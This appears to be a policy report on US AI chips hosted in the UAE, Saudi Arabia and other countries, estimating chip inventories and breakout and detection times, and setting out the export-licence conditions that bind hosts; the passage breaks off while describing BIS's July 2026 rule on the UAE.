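# Hosting AI chips in third countries under security conditions

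## What hosting AI chips abroad means, and what breakout time measures

A hosting arrangement is an agreement under which one state's AI chips are located in another state, on conditions that the first state sets. The supplier is the state whose export law governs the chips, in practice nearly always the United States. The host is the state where the chips are located. The operator is the company that runs the data center, and it may belong to the supplier, the host or neither. The United States announced such arrangements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025.

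The reasons for building abroad are mostly practical. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites slow grid connections, permit delays and local opposition in the United States, and cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth in the Gulf. The worry is that whoever controls enough AI chips can train powerful models on them, and a host government has at least partial control over the chips in its country.

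### Chips, data centers and what they can train

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's GB300. The largest models need far more than one chip, so companies connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a data center that supplies their power and cooling. Analysts usually measure a data center's size in megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking's power figures are estimates, some inferred from visible cooling equipment, and Epoch expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of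 the true value.

Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of power.

The number of chips matters because training a model takes an enormous number of small calculations, called FLOPs, to adjust its weights, the numbers that make it up. The total a party can perform is its number of chips, times the speed each one reaches in practice, times how long they run. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, while the original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. At that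 rate, the whole site would finish one such run in a little over a day, and a tenth of the site would take about two weeks. A run a hundred times larger would take the whole site more than four months and a tenth of it more than three and a half years. These times come from simple division and ignore the losses from coordinating more chips on one job. A party with few chips can therefore still train models, but runs beyond a certain size would take too long to be useful.

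Governments find chips easier to count than other inputs to AI development, such as engineers, data and electricity. But better algorithms reduce the computation a given capability requires, so a stock of chips that looks harmless today may not stay harmless. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that states should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over many sites. A host country with several mid-sized data centers may therefore have the equivalent of one large one.

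### Why US law reaches a chip in another country

US export controls still apply to a product after it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, defines the scope of the US export regulations in *Part 734*. The April 2026 text covers all items of US origin "wherever located". That rule alone would miss many AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Another provision covers foreign-made advanced chips bound for anywhere in the world if their makers used certain US technology or software, or made them in a plant that is itself a product of such technology.

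The regulations also cover what happens to the chips after delivery. Shipping them to another country counts as a "reexport". Changing their end use or end user within the same country counts as a "transfer", even if the chips don't move. If a Gulf telecom company bought chips for hospital software and then gave them to the army, the regulations would apply because of the change of user alone.

Other parts of the regulations determine whether a covered chip needs a licence, based on its type, destination and customer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that BIS has confirmed it still requires a licence for advanced chips going anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of a group of restricted countries that includes China. When BIS requires a licence, it can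 attach conditions, which is the legal basis for most hosting arrangements.

Legal authority over chips abroad does not, however, give the US physical control of them. US law authorises officials to check shipments abroad, but directs them to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. Complying with US rules also does not excuse an operator from complying with local ones. An operator can therefore receive contradictory but lawful orders from the two governments, and the host government can use its police to enforce its order on site.

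### Territory, ownership, operation and use

People often ask whose chips these are as if the question had one answer. It has four, and they can all be different.

A data center's location determines which country's courts and police have authority over it and whose power grid supplies it. Brookings notes that host governments, even close allies, may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. Ownership determines who may sell or move the chips. The operator holds the administrator passwords, hires the engineers and schedules the jobs. The user is the customer whose models are trained or run on the chips, and may be on another continent because customers work over a network.

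This separation is common in the industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company can even use hardware owned by a direct competitor. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user.

To see why the split matters for security, suppose that two sites in the same host country each contain 100,000 identical chips.

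| | Cloud-company site | State-company site |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Host | Host |
| Ownership | US cloud company | Local company owned by the host government |
| Operation | US cloud company, with its own engineers | The same local company |
| Use | Mostly a US AI developer; some local customers | Host ministries and local firms; a US developer rents a share |

The two sites would look the same in an inventory, but they differ in how easily and quietly the host's government could take all the chips for its own project. At the cloud-company site, it would have to seize them. It could send police, cut the power and lock out the staff, but it would then have to learn to run the machines without the owner's software or passwords, and the US company would notice at once. At the state-company site, the government's own employees could move its project to the front of the queue. Unless someone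 outside sees the records of what the chips are doing, the change may pass for ordinary business.

The cloud-company site is safer against the host, but it still carries other risks. The US company could run a forbidden job there itself, and the host might be unable to tell. A developer in a rival country might also rent time on either site through an intermediary, without any chip being moved. Brookings takes a compatible view, that the severity of the risk varies with the operator, the kind of work and the host's alignment with the United States.

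### Breakout time and detection time

How bad any of these moves would be depends on how long it takes. Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to break a limit until it has the AI capability that the limit forbids. Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it. The ideas come from nuclear arms control, where breakout, as Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) explains, is the time a country needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, and where the 2015 deal with Iran stretched it to about twelve months so that other states could react. (The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, uses "detection time" for the time available to detect a diversion. The definition above concerns the time that detection actually takes.)

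A limit protects the other parties only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Response time is the time between learning of a violation and having acted effectively against it, whether by stopping deliveries, restarting one's own paused program, or using force. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recalls the strategist Fred Iklé's argument that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. If nobody would respond, response time is in effect infinite and the quality of the inspections makes no difference.

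The inequality is a little too generous because breakout time starts when the host decides to break out, while detection time starts at the first violation, which may come later. If the host spends the first four months lawfully hiring engineers and testing software on its permitted share of the chips, there is no violation to detect during that time. With a breakout time of nine months, the others then have five months to notice and act.

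Breakout time also changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause between a leading and a following AI power and states the same rule formally: the delay before detection plus the delay before response must be shorter than the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although nobody has cheated and the gap in capability has not changed. An inspection system that can take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. These figures depend on assumed inputs and should not be applied to the Gulf, but the mechanism applies well enough. Every new delivery of chips shortens the time a host would need to break out,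 whatever its intentions.

Estimates also need an end point, which is harder to define for dangerous AI than for a nuclear weapon, where it can be set at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One option is to count FLOP and treat the completion of a training run above a fixed size as the breakout. Inspectors could in principle check this, though size is only a proxy for danger. A forum post of September 2026, *AI breakout time*, instead proposes starting from a dangerous capability, such as AI that improves itself without human help, and setting the permitted level far enough below it that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach it. The post proposes so wide a margin because existing models speed up work on their successors, which makes the last stretch the fastest and the estimate unreliable. Breakout time therefore depends on the models a party starts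 with as well as its chips. A host that seizes a site and finds the weights of a strong model there begins much closer to the end point than one that finds only the machines.

Breakout time measures capacity, not intent, as the Arms Control Association stresses in the case of Iran. A short breakout time is therefore not evidence of a plan to break out.

### Which limit, and whose breakout

A host can break two kinds of limit. The first is the supplier's conditions, such as who may own or rent the chips, which are already set out in licences, contracts and agreements between governments. The second is a cap in an AI treaty, for example on the size of training runs. Such caps have only been proposed, including in the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which mentions moving key AI infrastructure to third countries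 that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

The two limits should not be confused, because the times needed to break them differ greatly. A host that opens an account for a forbidden customer breaks the supplier's conditions within minutes, even if it has trained nothing. To exceed a treaty cap, it would have to complete a large training run, which takes weeks or months even with every chip on the site. Breaking one limit also does not necessarily mean breaking the other. The United States, for example, could use chips in the Gulf to exceed a future cap without violating its own export law. Since no cap is in force, any estimate of breakout against one has to assume a figure and state it.

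Hosting can change breakout time for three parties, and not necessarily in the same direction. The host gains a finished site on its own soil. This matters because even the fastest frontier facility to date took around four months to build, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take twelve. The supplier may lose some control over chips it would otherwise keep at home, or almost none if its own companies run them remotely. The supplier's rival, which for the United States means above all China, owns nothing at the site but might divert the chips, use them remotely, or copy the weights stored there. These risks can make an arrangement look careless even if it looks prudent when only the host is considered.

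Anyone judging a particular arrangement should therefore start with the inventory, because every later estimate depends on the number of working chips, and then establish which conditions are binding, since without them there can be no violation. The next step is to examine the checks on location and use, which determine detection time. After that, the assessor can estimate breakout time, first for the host and then for the supplier and the rival. The assessment should also cover physical risk, because an attack can take chips away from everyone at once. Whether the site could serve a treaty between rivals should be considered last, because it depends on all the other findings.

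## Establish what has been agreed and what is installed

An inventory of a host's AI chips needs four separate figures. Announced chips are those a company or government says it plans to install. Licensed chips are those the supplier's government has approved for export. Delivered chips have reached the host country. Running chips are operating in a data center with power, cooling and a network. Only running chips can train a model today, but press reports often present one of the other three figures as the number of chips running.

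Counting planned chips as installed can produce impossible totals. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), a ranking by a Texas data center company, credited the UAE with computing power equal to 23.1 million H100s. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, repeated the ranking and its claim that the country "has" 188,000 AI chips. But *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the biggest sites, puts the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate was roughly 15 million. The ranking's own figures are also inconsistent, since each of the 188,000 chips would need the computing power of more than 120 H100s. The ranking probably drew on an Epoch AI data set that lists planned sites alongside existing ones. Epoch AI's data lists the first phase of the UAE's largest project as planned for 2029, with a note calling its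 performance "a very very rough guess".

Some gap between announced and running chips is normal for new hardware anywhere. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks publicly known clusters, counted 100,128 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in operation worldwide on 1 July 2026. Operators were still installing another 308,640, and 1.66 million had only been announced, so under 5 percent of the total was running. A Gulf project with few running chips is therefore not necessarily failing, but its announced total is a poor guide to how many chips the host could seize this year.

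### Units and cross-checks

An assessor has to convert the figures to one unit before adding them up. Some companies count chips and others megawatts, and Microsoft counts in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Based on Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 is equivalent to about 3.2 A100s, and one GB300 to about 2.5 H100s.

Chip counts can be checked against power capacity. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, expects 14 megawatts to supply about 6,000 B300s, close relatives of the GB300, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) assumes that 35,000 chips of the same generation would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or 2.9 kilowatts per chip. At these rates, a 100-megawatt data center can hold about 35,000 to 43,000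 of these chips, and anyone who claims it holds 200,000 has probably confused planned chips with delivered ones.

Satellite images help establish whether a site exists and how large it is. Epoch AI combines them with permits and company disclosures, then uses a model to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the images as an independent check, because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves. The images show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, but not how many racks inside are full, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit on installed computing capacity than a measurement of it.

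The other common error is double counting, because the chip maker, the landlord and the tenant may each announce the same chips. Air Street Press sensibly counts each cluster once, under its owner or operator, and ignores tenants. Other counts should do the same.

### The United Arab Emirates

Microsoft's chips are the best-documented part of the UAE inventory. In April 2024 the company announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

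Microsoft (2025) reported in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s. That is only about 7,500 GB300s, which would need roughly 20 megawatts. The 35,000 chips Washington later approved for G42 are counted in a much larger unit. Microsoft said it could now ship the GB300s, so they count as licensed. The company runs its UAE data centers itself and uses the chips to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

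The much larger plans date from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a framework between the two governments and a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles. G42 would build the campus and operate it with US companies. Large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers would use the computing power.

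The best-known figure for this framework, which comes from press reports, is up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42. This is an upper limit on imports, not an order. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* repeated the figure in July 2026, and EnterpriseAM, a business news service, says the period it covers ends in 2027. The figure is at least consistent with the campus plan, since 5 gigawatts would hold roughly 1.7 to 2.1 million GB300s, or about four years of deliveries at the full rate.

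A week after the campus announcement, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank launched Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. The companies planned to use GB300s and to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to Gulf Today (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user, which makes the site a mixture of the two types compared earlier. The phrase "in partnership" does not specify who holds the administrator passwords.

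Chip exports lagged behind the plans. EnterpriseAM reported that the first exports approved under the framework would go to US-linked data center operators and none to G42, and that the number was undisclosed. On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security, G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) nevertheless described the campus as "on schedule".

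The first delivery took almost another six months. On 8 May 2026 the ambassador announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports the announcement but gives neither the number of chips nor the recipient. Just Security treats the batch as G42's and reports that the company had received nothing more before mid-July.

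Until July 2026, G42's licence allowed it to import at most the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, however many it had announced. That month BIS moved the UAE into the export category of close US allies, and G42 and a number of US companies there no longer need individual licences. Later deliveries may therefore never appear in a published approval, which makes it harder to keep an inventory of chips.

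Stargate UAE was still under construction on 23 November 2026, according to Epoch AI. UAE Preferred names Khazna Data Centers as the developer and had reported a third-quarter target for the first 200 megawatts. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected date, and in mid-November IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the same capacity as "supposed to be live this year". The size of the first phase is also unclear. UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts, while Middle East AI News gives 250 and mentions 300 and 500 as unconfirmed figures from officials.

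The cautious figure for confirmed running capacity at Stargate UAE is therefore zero. Some halls may already be working, since a site can be partly in use during construction, but a delay into 2027 would not be surprising. Just Security cites a model in which, before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average. Counting from May 2025, that would be March 2027.

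The power and chip figures also don't match. The first 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000 to 86,000 GB300s, at least twice what G42's licence allowed. Another partner may own some of the chips (Epoch AI mentions Oracle as a possible buyer), the rest may come without a licence under the July rule, or the first phase may open half empty. How much of the site belongs to G42, which the host's national security adviser controls, depends on which explanation is right.

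Epoch AI projects the full gigawatt for the first quarter of 2028, with about 2.0 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly twice what a gigawatt of GB300s would provide, so the projection presumably assumes newer chips in the later buildings. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are much less certain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Each data center would need its own line in the inventory, and so do sites that have stopped working. Amazon's UAE data centers, which Iranian attacks damaged in March 2026, were still not back to normal service in September, so any AI chips in them count as delivered rather than running.

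### Saudi Arabia

Most of Saudi Arabia's plans run through Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts in the kingdom over five years, with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. That November, HUMAIN (2025) raised the target to up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but the new total covers both Saudi Arabia and the United States. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* points out this change, while Air Street Press lists all 600,000 under Saudi Arabia. Chips that Humain installs in the United States should not be counted in the Saudi total, because they need no export licence and are beyond the reach of Saudi police.

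The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips on the same day the 600,000-chip target was announced. The approval covers about 6 percent of that target, or a somewhat larger share of however many of those chips Humain plans to install in Saudi Arabia.

Several partners have announced plans of their own:

- Amazon (2025) planned to provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 accelerators with Humain in one facility, including both GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips.
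- Elon Musk's company xAI, which Humain named as a partner in its November announcement, planned a site of about 500 megawatts.
- AMD, Nvidia's main rival, agreed to supply chips for 500 megawatts within five years, and Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

Adding these figures together could count some chips twice, because Humain may already include some of Amazon's and xAI's chips in its 600,000. Counting only Nvidia chips would make the total too low, because it would leave out the AMD and Qualcomm deals.

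Much less is known about what has arrived. Just Security reports that Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and that some government services were reportedly using them. Some chips have therefore probably arrived, but the number is unknown. In March 2026, MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) reported that Humain's sites in Riyadh and Dammam were expected to open by the end of June with 100 megawatts each, and that the company had begun installing Qualcomm racks. The two sites would have room for at least twice as many chips as the November approval covers.

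Humain's plans from autumn 2026 are smaller and more specific. In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes, citing The National, reports that the first phase is 6,000 B300s, which Humain planned to start installing before the end of the year. About 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow in 2027. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of the 70 megawatts in this second phase, and Humain's own cloud service would get the other 20. Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts count toward its earlier targets.

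Financing is better evidence than a target, because a lender pays for particular equipment. In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips with a load of about 25 megawatts, which would be roughly 9,000 to 11,000 of the GB300 generation, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt of future capacity. Humain is therefore borrowing for fairly few chips relative to the size of the site it is preparing for.

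The same caution applies to Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports a planned total of 360 megawatts, which will open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. The 360 megawatts may be one stage of the 1.5-gigawatt plan. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts there.

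The July 2026 rule change did not cover Saudi Arabia, and there has been no public sign of a similar rule for it since. The approval for 35,000 GB300-equivalents therefore remains the only published limit on Humain's imports. The October plan for 27,000 Vera Rubin chips could exceed that limit, because a Vera Rubin chip is faster than a GB300 and so counts as more than one GB300-equivalent.

### Hosts outside the Gulf

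Many other hosts have no special arrangement with the United States because they don't need one. France, South Korea and India are in the export category that the UAE joined in July 2026, so buyers there can generally import US chips without individual licences. As in the UAE, this exemption doesn't cover companies with a parent in China or another restricted country.

France had one of the larger confirmed GB300 clusters by July 2026. Air Street Press lists 13,800 of the chips running at a site belonging to the AI company Mistral. Neither G42 nor Humain has published a comparable figure. South Korea and India look more like the Gulf, with large announcements and far fewer chips confirmed as running. The Korean government has a program for 260,000 Blackwell chips, but the index shows only about 5,000 running, at Naver Cloud and SK Telecom. For India, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part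 of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists one announcement of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. The largest Indian cluster of standalone Blackwell chips in Air Street's summary has 1,024 chips.

Chips that arrive in Malaysia may not stay there. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. A gap this large makes Malaysian delivery figures an unreliable measure of what is installed, although trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China by all routes through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), more than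 seven times the computing power that Washington approved for G42.

### Shares of world computing power

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on US soil in May 2025. Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share at about 5 percent in 2026 and China's at about 11 percent measured by electrical power, but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. China's share is based on who owns chips rather than where they are, so it can't simply be added to the others.

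The table below shows each host's figure as a share of the estimated world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The large sites that *Largest AI Data Center* tracks individually account for only 5.2 million of that total. The stock has grown since March, so the true shares for December are somewhat lower.

A future site's share of world capacity should be calculated from a projected total. Dividing Stargate UAE's projected 2.0 million by the March figure would give 10 percent, which is far too high. Europe 2031 puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, currently growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 145 gigawatts in two years, and a 1-gigawatt site would account for 0.7 percent. Growth will probably slow, so about 1 percent is a reasonable estimate.

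Even if every chip covered by a published licence figure were running, the UAE would have about 0.6 percent of the March total and Saudi Arabia about 0.4 percent. The UAE could have more, because other US operators have licences of undisclosed size and many buyers have not needed a licence since July.

| Host and chips | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Source and date of the chip figure |
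|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Microsoft | Installed | 6,800 | 0.03% | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| UAE, Microsoft | Licensed | 19,000 | 0.09% | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| UAE, G42 | Licensed; first batch delivered by May 2026, number unpublished | 87,500 | 0.4% | U.S. Department of Commerce, November 2025 |
| UAE, full Stargate UAE | Under construction, projected for early 2028 | 2,021,000 | About 1% of the 2028 total | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
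| Saudi Arabia, Humain | Licensed; some delivered in December 2025, number unpublished | 87,500 | 0.4% | U.S. Department of Commerce, November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's 6,000 B300s | Planned from late 2026 | 15,000 | 0.07% | EconoTimes, October 2026 |
| France, Mistral | Running | 34,500 | 0.2% | Air Street Press, July 2026 |
| South Korea, Naver Cloud and SK Telecom | Running | About 12,000 | 0.06% | Air Street Press, July 2026 |
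| India, E2E Networks | Running | About 2,500 | 0.01% | Air Street Press, July 2026 |
| Malaysia | No reliable count | Unknown | Unknown | Epoch AI, September 2026 (trade data only) |

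## Identify which conditions bind and when they lapse

The same 35,000 chips can come with many duties or almost none, depending on the legal form in which the supplier approves the export. The form also determines how easily the supplier can add or remove conditions later. US rules have contained five such forms since 2024. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE's main chip buyers from individual licences, the tightest form, to one of the loosest.

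### Five forms of approval

| Legal form | What the supplier can demand | What it can see | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a shipment or a fixed quantity | Any condition it attaches, on users, security or reports | Buyer, declared use and quantity before export; afterwards, whatever the conditions oblige the buyer to report | The unused part of the licence, and later licences |
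| Advance approval of a data center operator (October 2024) | Security plans, customer lists, on-site reviews, assurances from the host government | Chips received, customers and use of the chips, every six months | The approval, entirely or in part |
| National cap (January 2025, rescinded that May) | A ceiling on imports for the whole country, and security standards for large sites | The running total of exports to the country | Later allocations |
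| List of approved recipients (UAE, July 2026) | Evidence of good compliance when a company applies | Little after approval, unless the recipient volunteers it | A recipient's place on the list |
| Favoured-country status | Respect for general rules on use and users | Ordinary trade records | The country's status |

In every row, withdrawal stops future deliveries but does not bring back chips already in the host country. However, using those chips in breach of a condition would violate US law.

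BIS can tailor the conditions of an individual licence to one buyer and one site. The Biden administration used licence conditions in its policy toward the UAE, which CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes as access to computing power "with strings attached". But approval can be slow. After the US and UAE governments announced their framework in May 2025, G42 waited six months for its first approval under it.

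In October 2024, BIS tried to speed up licensing for trusted operators through an advance approval, the data center validated end user programme, which it set out in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. An operator applies once and can then import chips for specified data centers without a licence for each shipment. It has to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, disclose dealings with organisations on US blacklists, and explain how much computing power each kind of use requires. The host's government also has to give assurances. BIS can forbid the operator to provide computing power above set thresholds to customers from countries of concern, which directly limits remote access.

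Under the programme, whatever the form of approval, the conditions on an item stop binding operators once that item no longer needs a licence for the data center's location. Washington can therefore end the conditions on chips already installed in a country by loosening its controls on that country, without amending any approvals.

The national cap came in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, the rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and gave countries allocations measured in "total processing performance", the combined speed of all the chips. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, notes that the UAE was in the middle of three tiers, with a cap. The rule also controlled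 exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes security conditions for risky locations that store such models or house large clusters. Large operators could apply for universal or national validated end user approval, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) introduced filing codes for these approvals.

Of the five forms, only a national cap limits the total computing power in a country regardless of who buys it. That total matters for breakout because a host government can seize chips from several owners at once.

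The cap never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for a few provisions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). AGORA's database entry, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, still has the full text and marks the rule as defunct.

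US regulations still require a licence for the most advanced chips going to any country, but BIS has chosen to enforce this requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a parent in a restricted country. BIS explains this policy in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the Federal Register notice that contains the July 2026 rule. Buyers in favoured countries such as France or South Korea therefore depend on enforcement guidance, which BIS could presumably withdraw without writing a new rule.

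### What the UAE's buyers had accepted by mid-2026

Most of what the public knows about the conditions comes from the companies that had to meet them.

*Chinese equipment and business.* G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and built its UAE data centers with only Western-made hardware, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that the company removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in April 2024. The Senate Banking Democrats doubt that the break was complete, citing press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm.

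G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centers. It also monitors the use of its chips for signs that a customer is training a very large model. Semafor published this account while G42 was lobbying for a licence, so it describes what the company wanted Washington to know about its security.

*Reporting.* The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the U.S. Department of Commerce did not list. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" on the day of the announcement, so the details may not have been final. Two months later, Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) mentioned publishing the requirements as a policy option. G42 announced that its compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment,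 would govern the chips, and described it as approved under BIS guidelines. By February 2026, G42 had also agreed to build a system that would let US officials check for prohibited access to its clusters. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told Congress about the system. TNW treats it as a second concession after the break with Huawei.

G42 encrypts its computing systems to a US government standard and keeps them physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, which makes model weights harder to steal. But neither the Commerce Department's November statement nor the July 2026 rule mentions weights. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which did control them.

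The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology, according to TNW, and Microsoft also took a seat on G42's board. Because the agreement is a contract, Microsoft has to enforce it, not BIS. A change in US export rules does not by itself end it, but the parties can presumably amend it without public notice. No public copy is known, and it isn't clear whether the agreement covers chips G42 buys directly from Nvidia.

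Microsoft's own chips came under separate licences. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, spoke of "very strict conditions" in November 2025, but neither Microsoft nor BIS has published the licences.

Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that Washington approved chips for US companies in the UAE in October 2025, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount in the United States. When G42 received its own approval, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would keep matching in the United States what it builds in the UAE. These investments give the UAE assets it could lose in a dispute, but they don't limit what anyone does with the chips in Abu Dhabi. An assessor should count them as part of the price of approval, not as a security condition.

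### The rule of 10 July 2026, clause by clause

**Country group.** BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which face extra restrictions over chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and added it to A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. Most of the immediate effect is on other goods, such as drones and satellites. The move alone would have ended the chip licence requirement for ordinary buyers in the UAE, so BIS wrote an exception to keep it. For chips, the UAE has a list of approved recipients instead of general favoured-country treatment.

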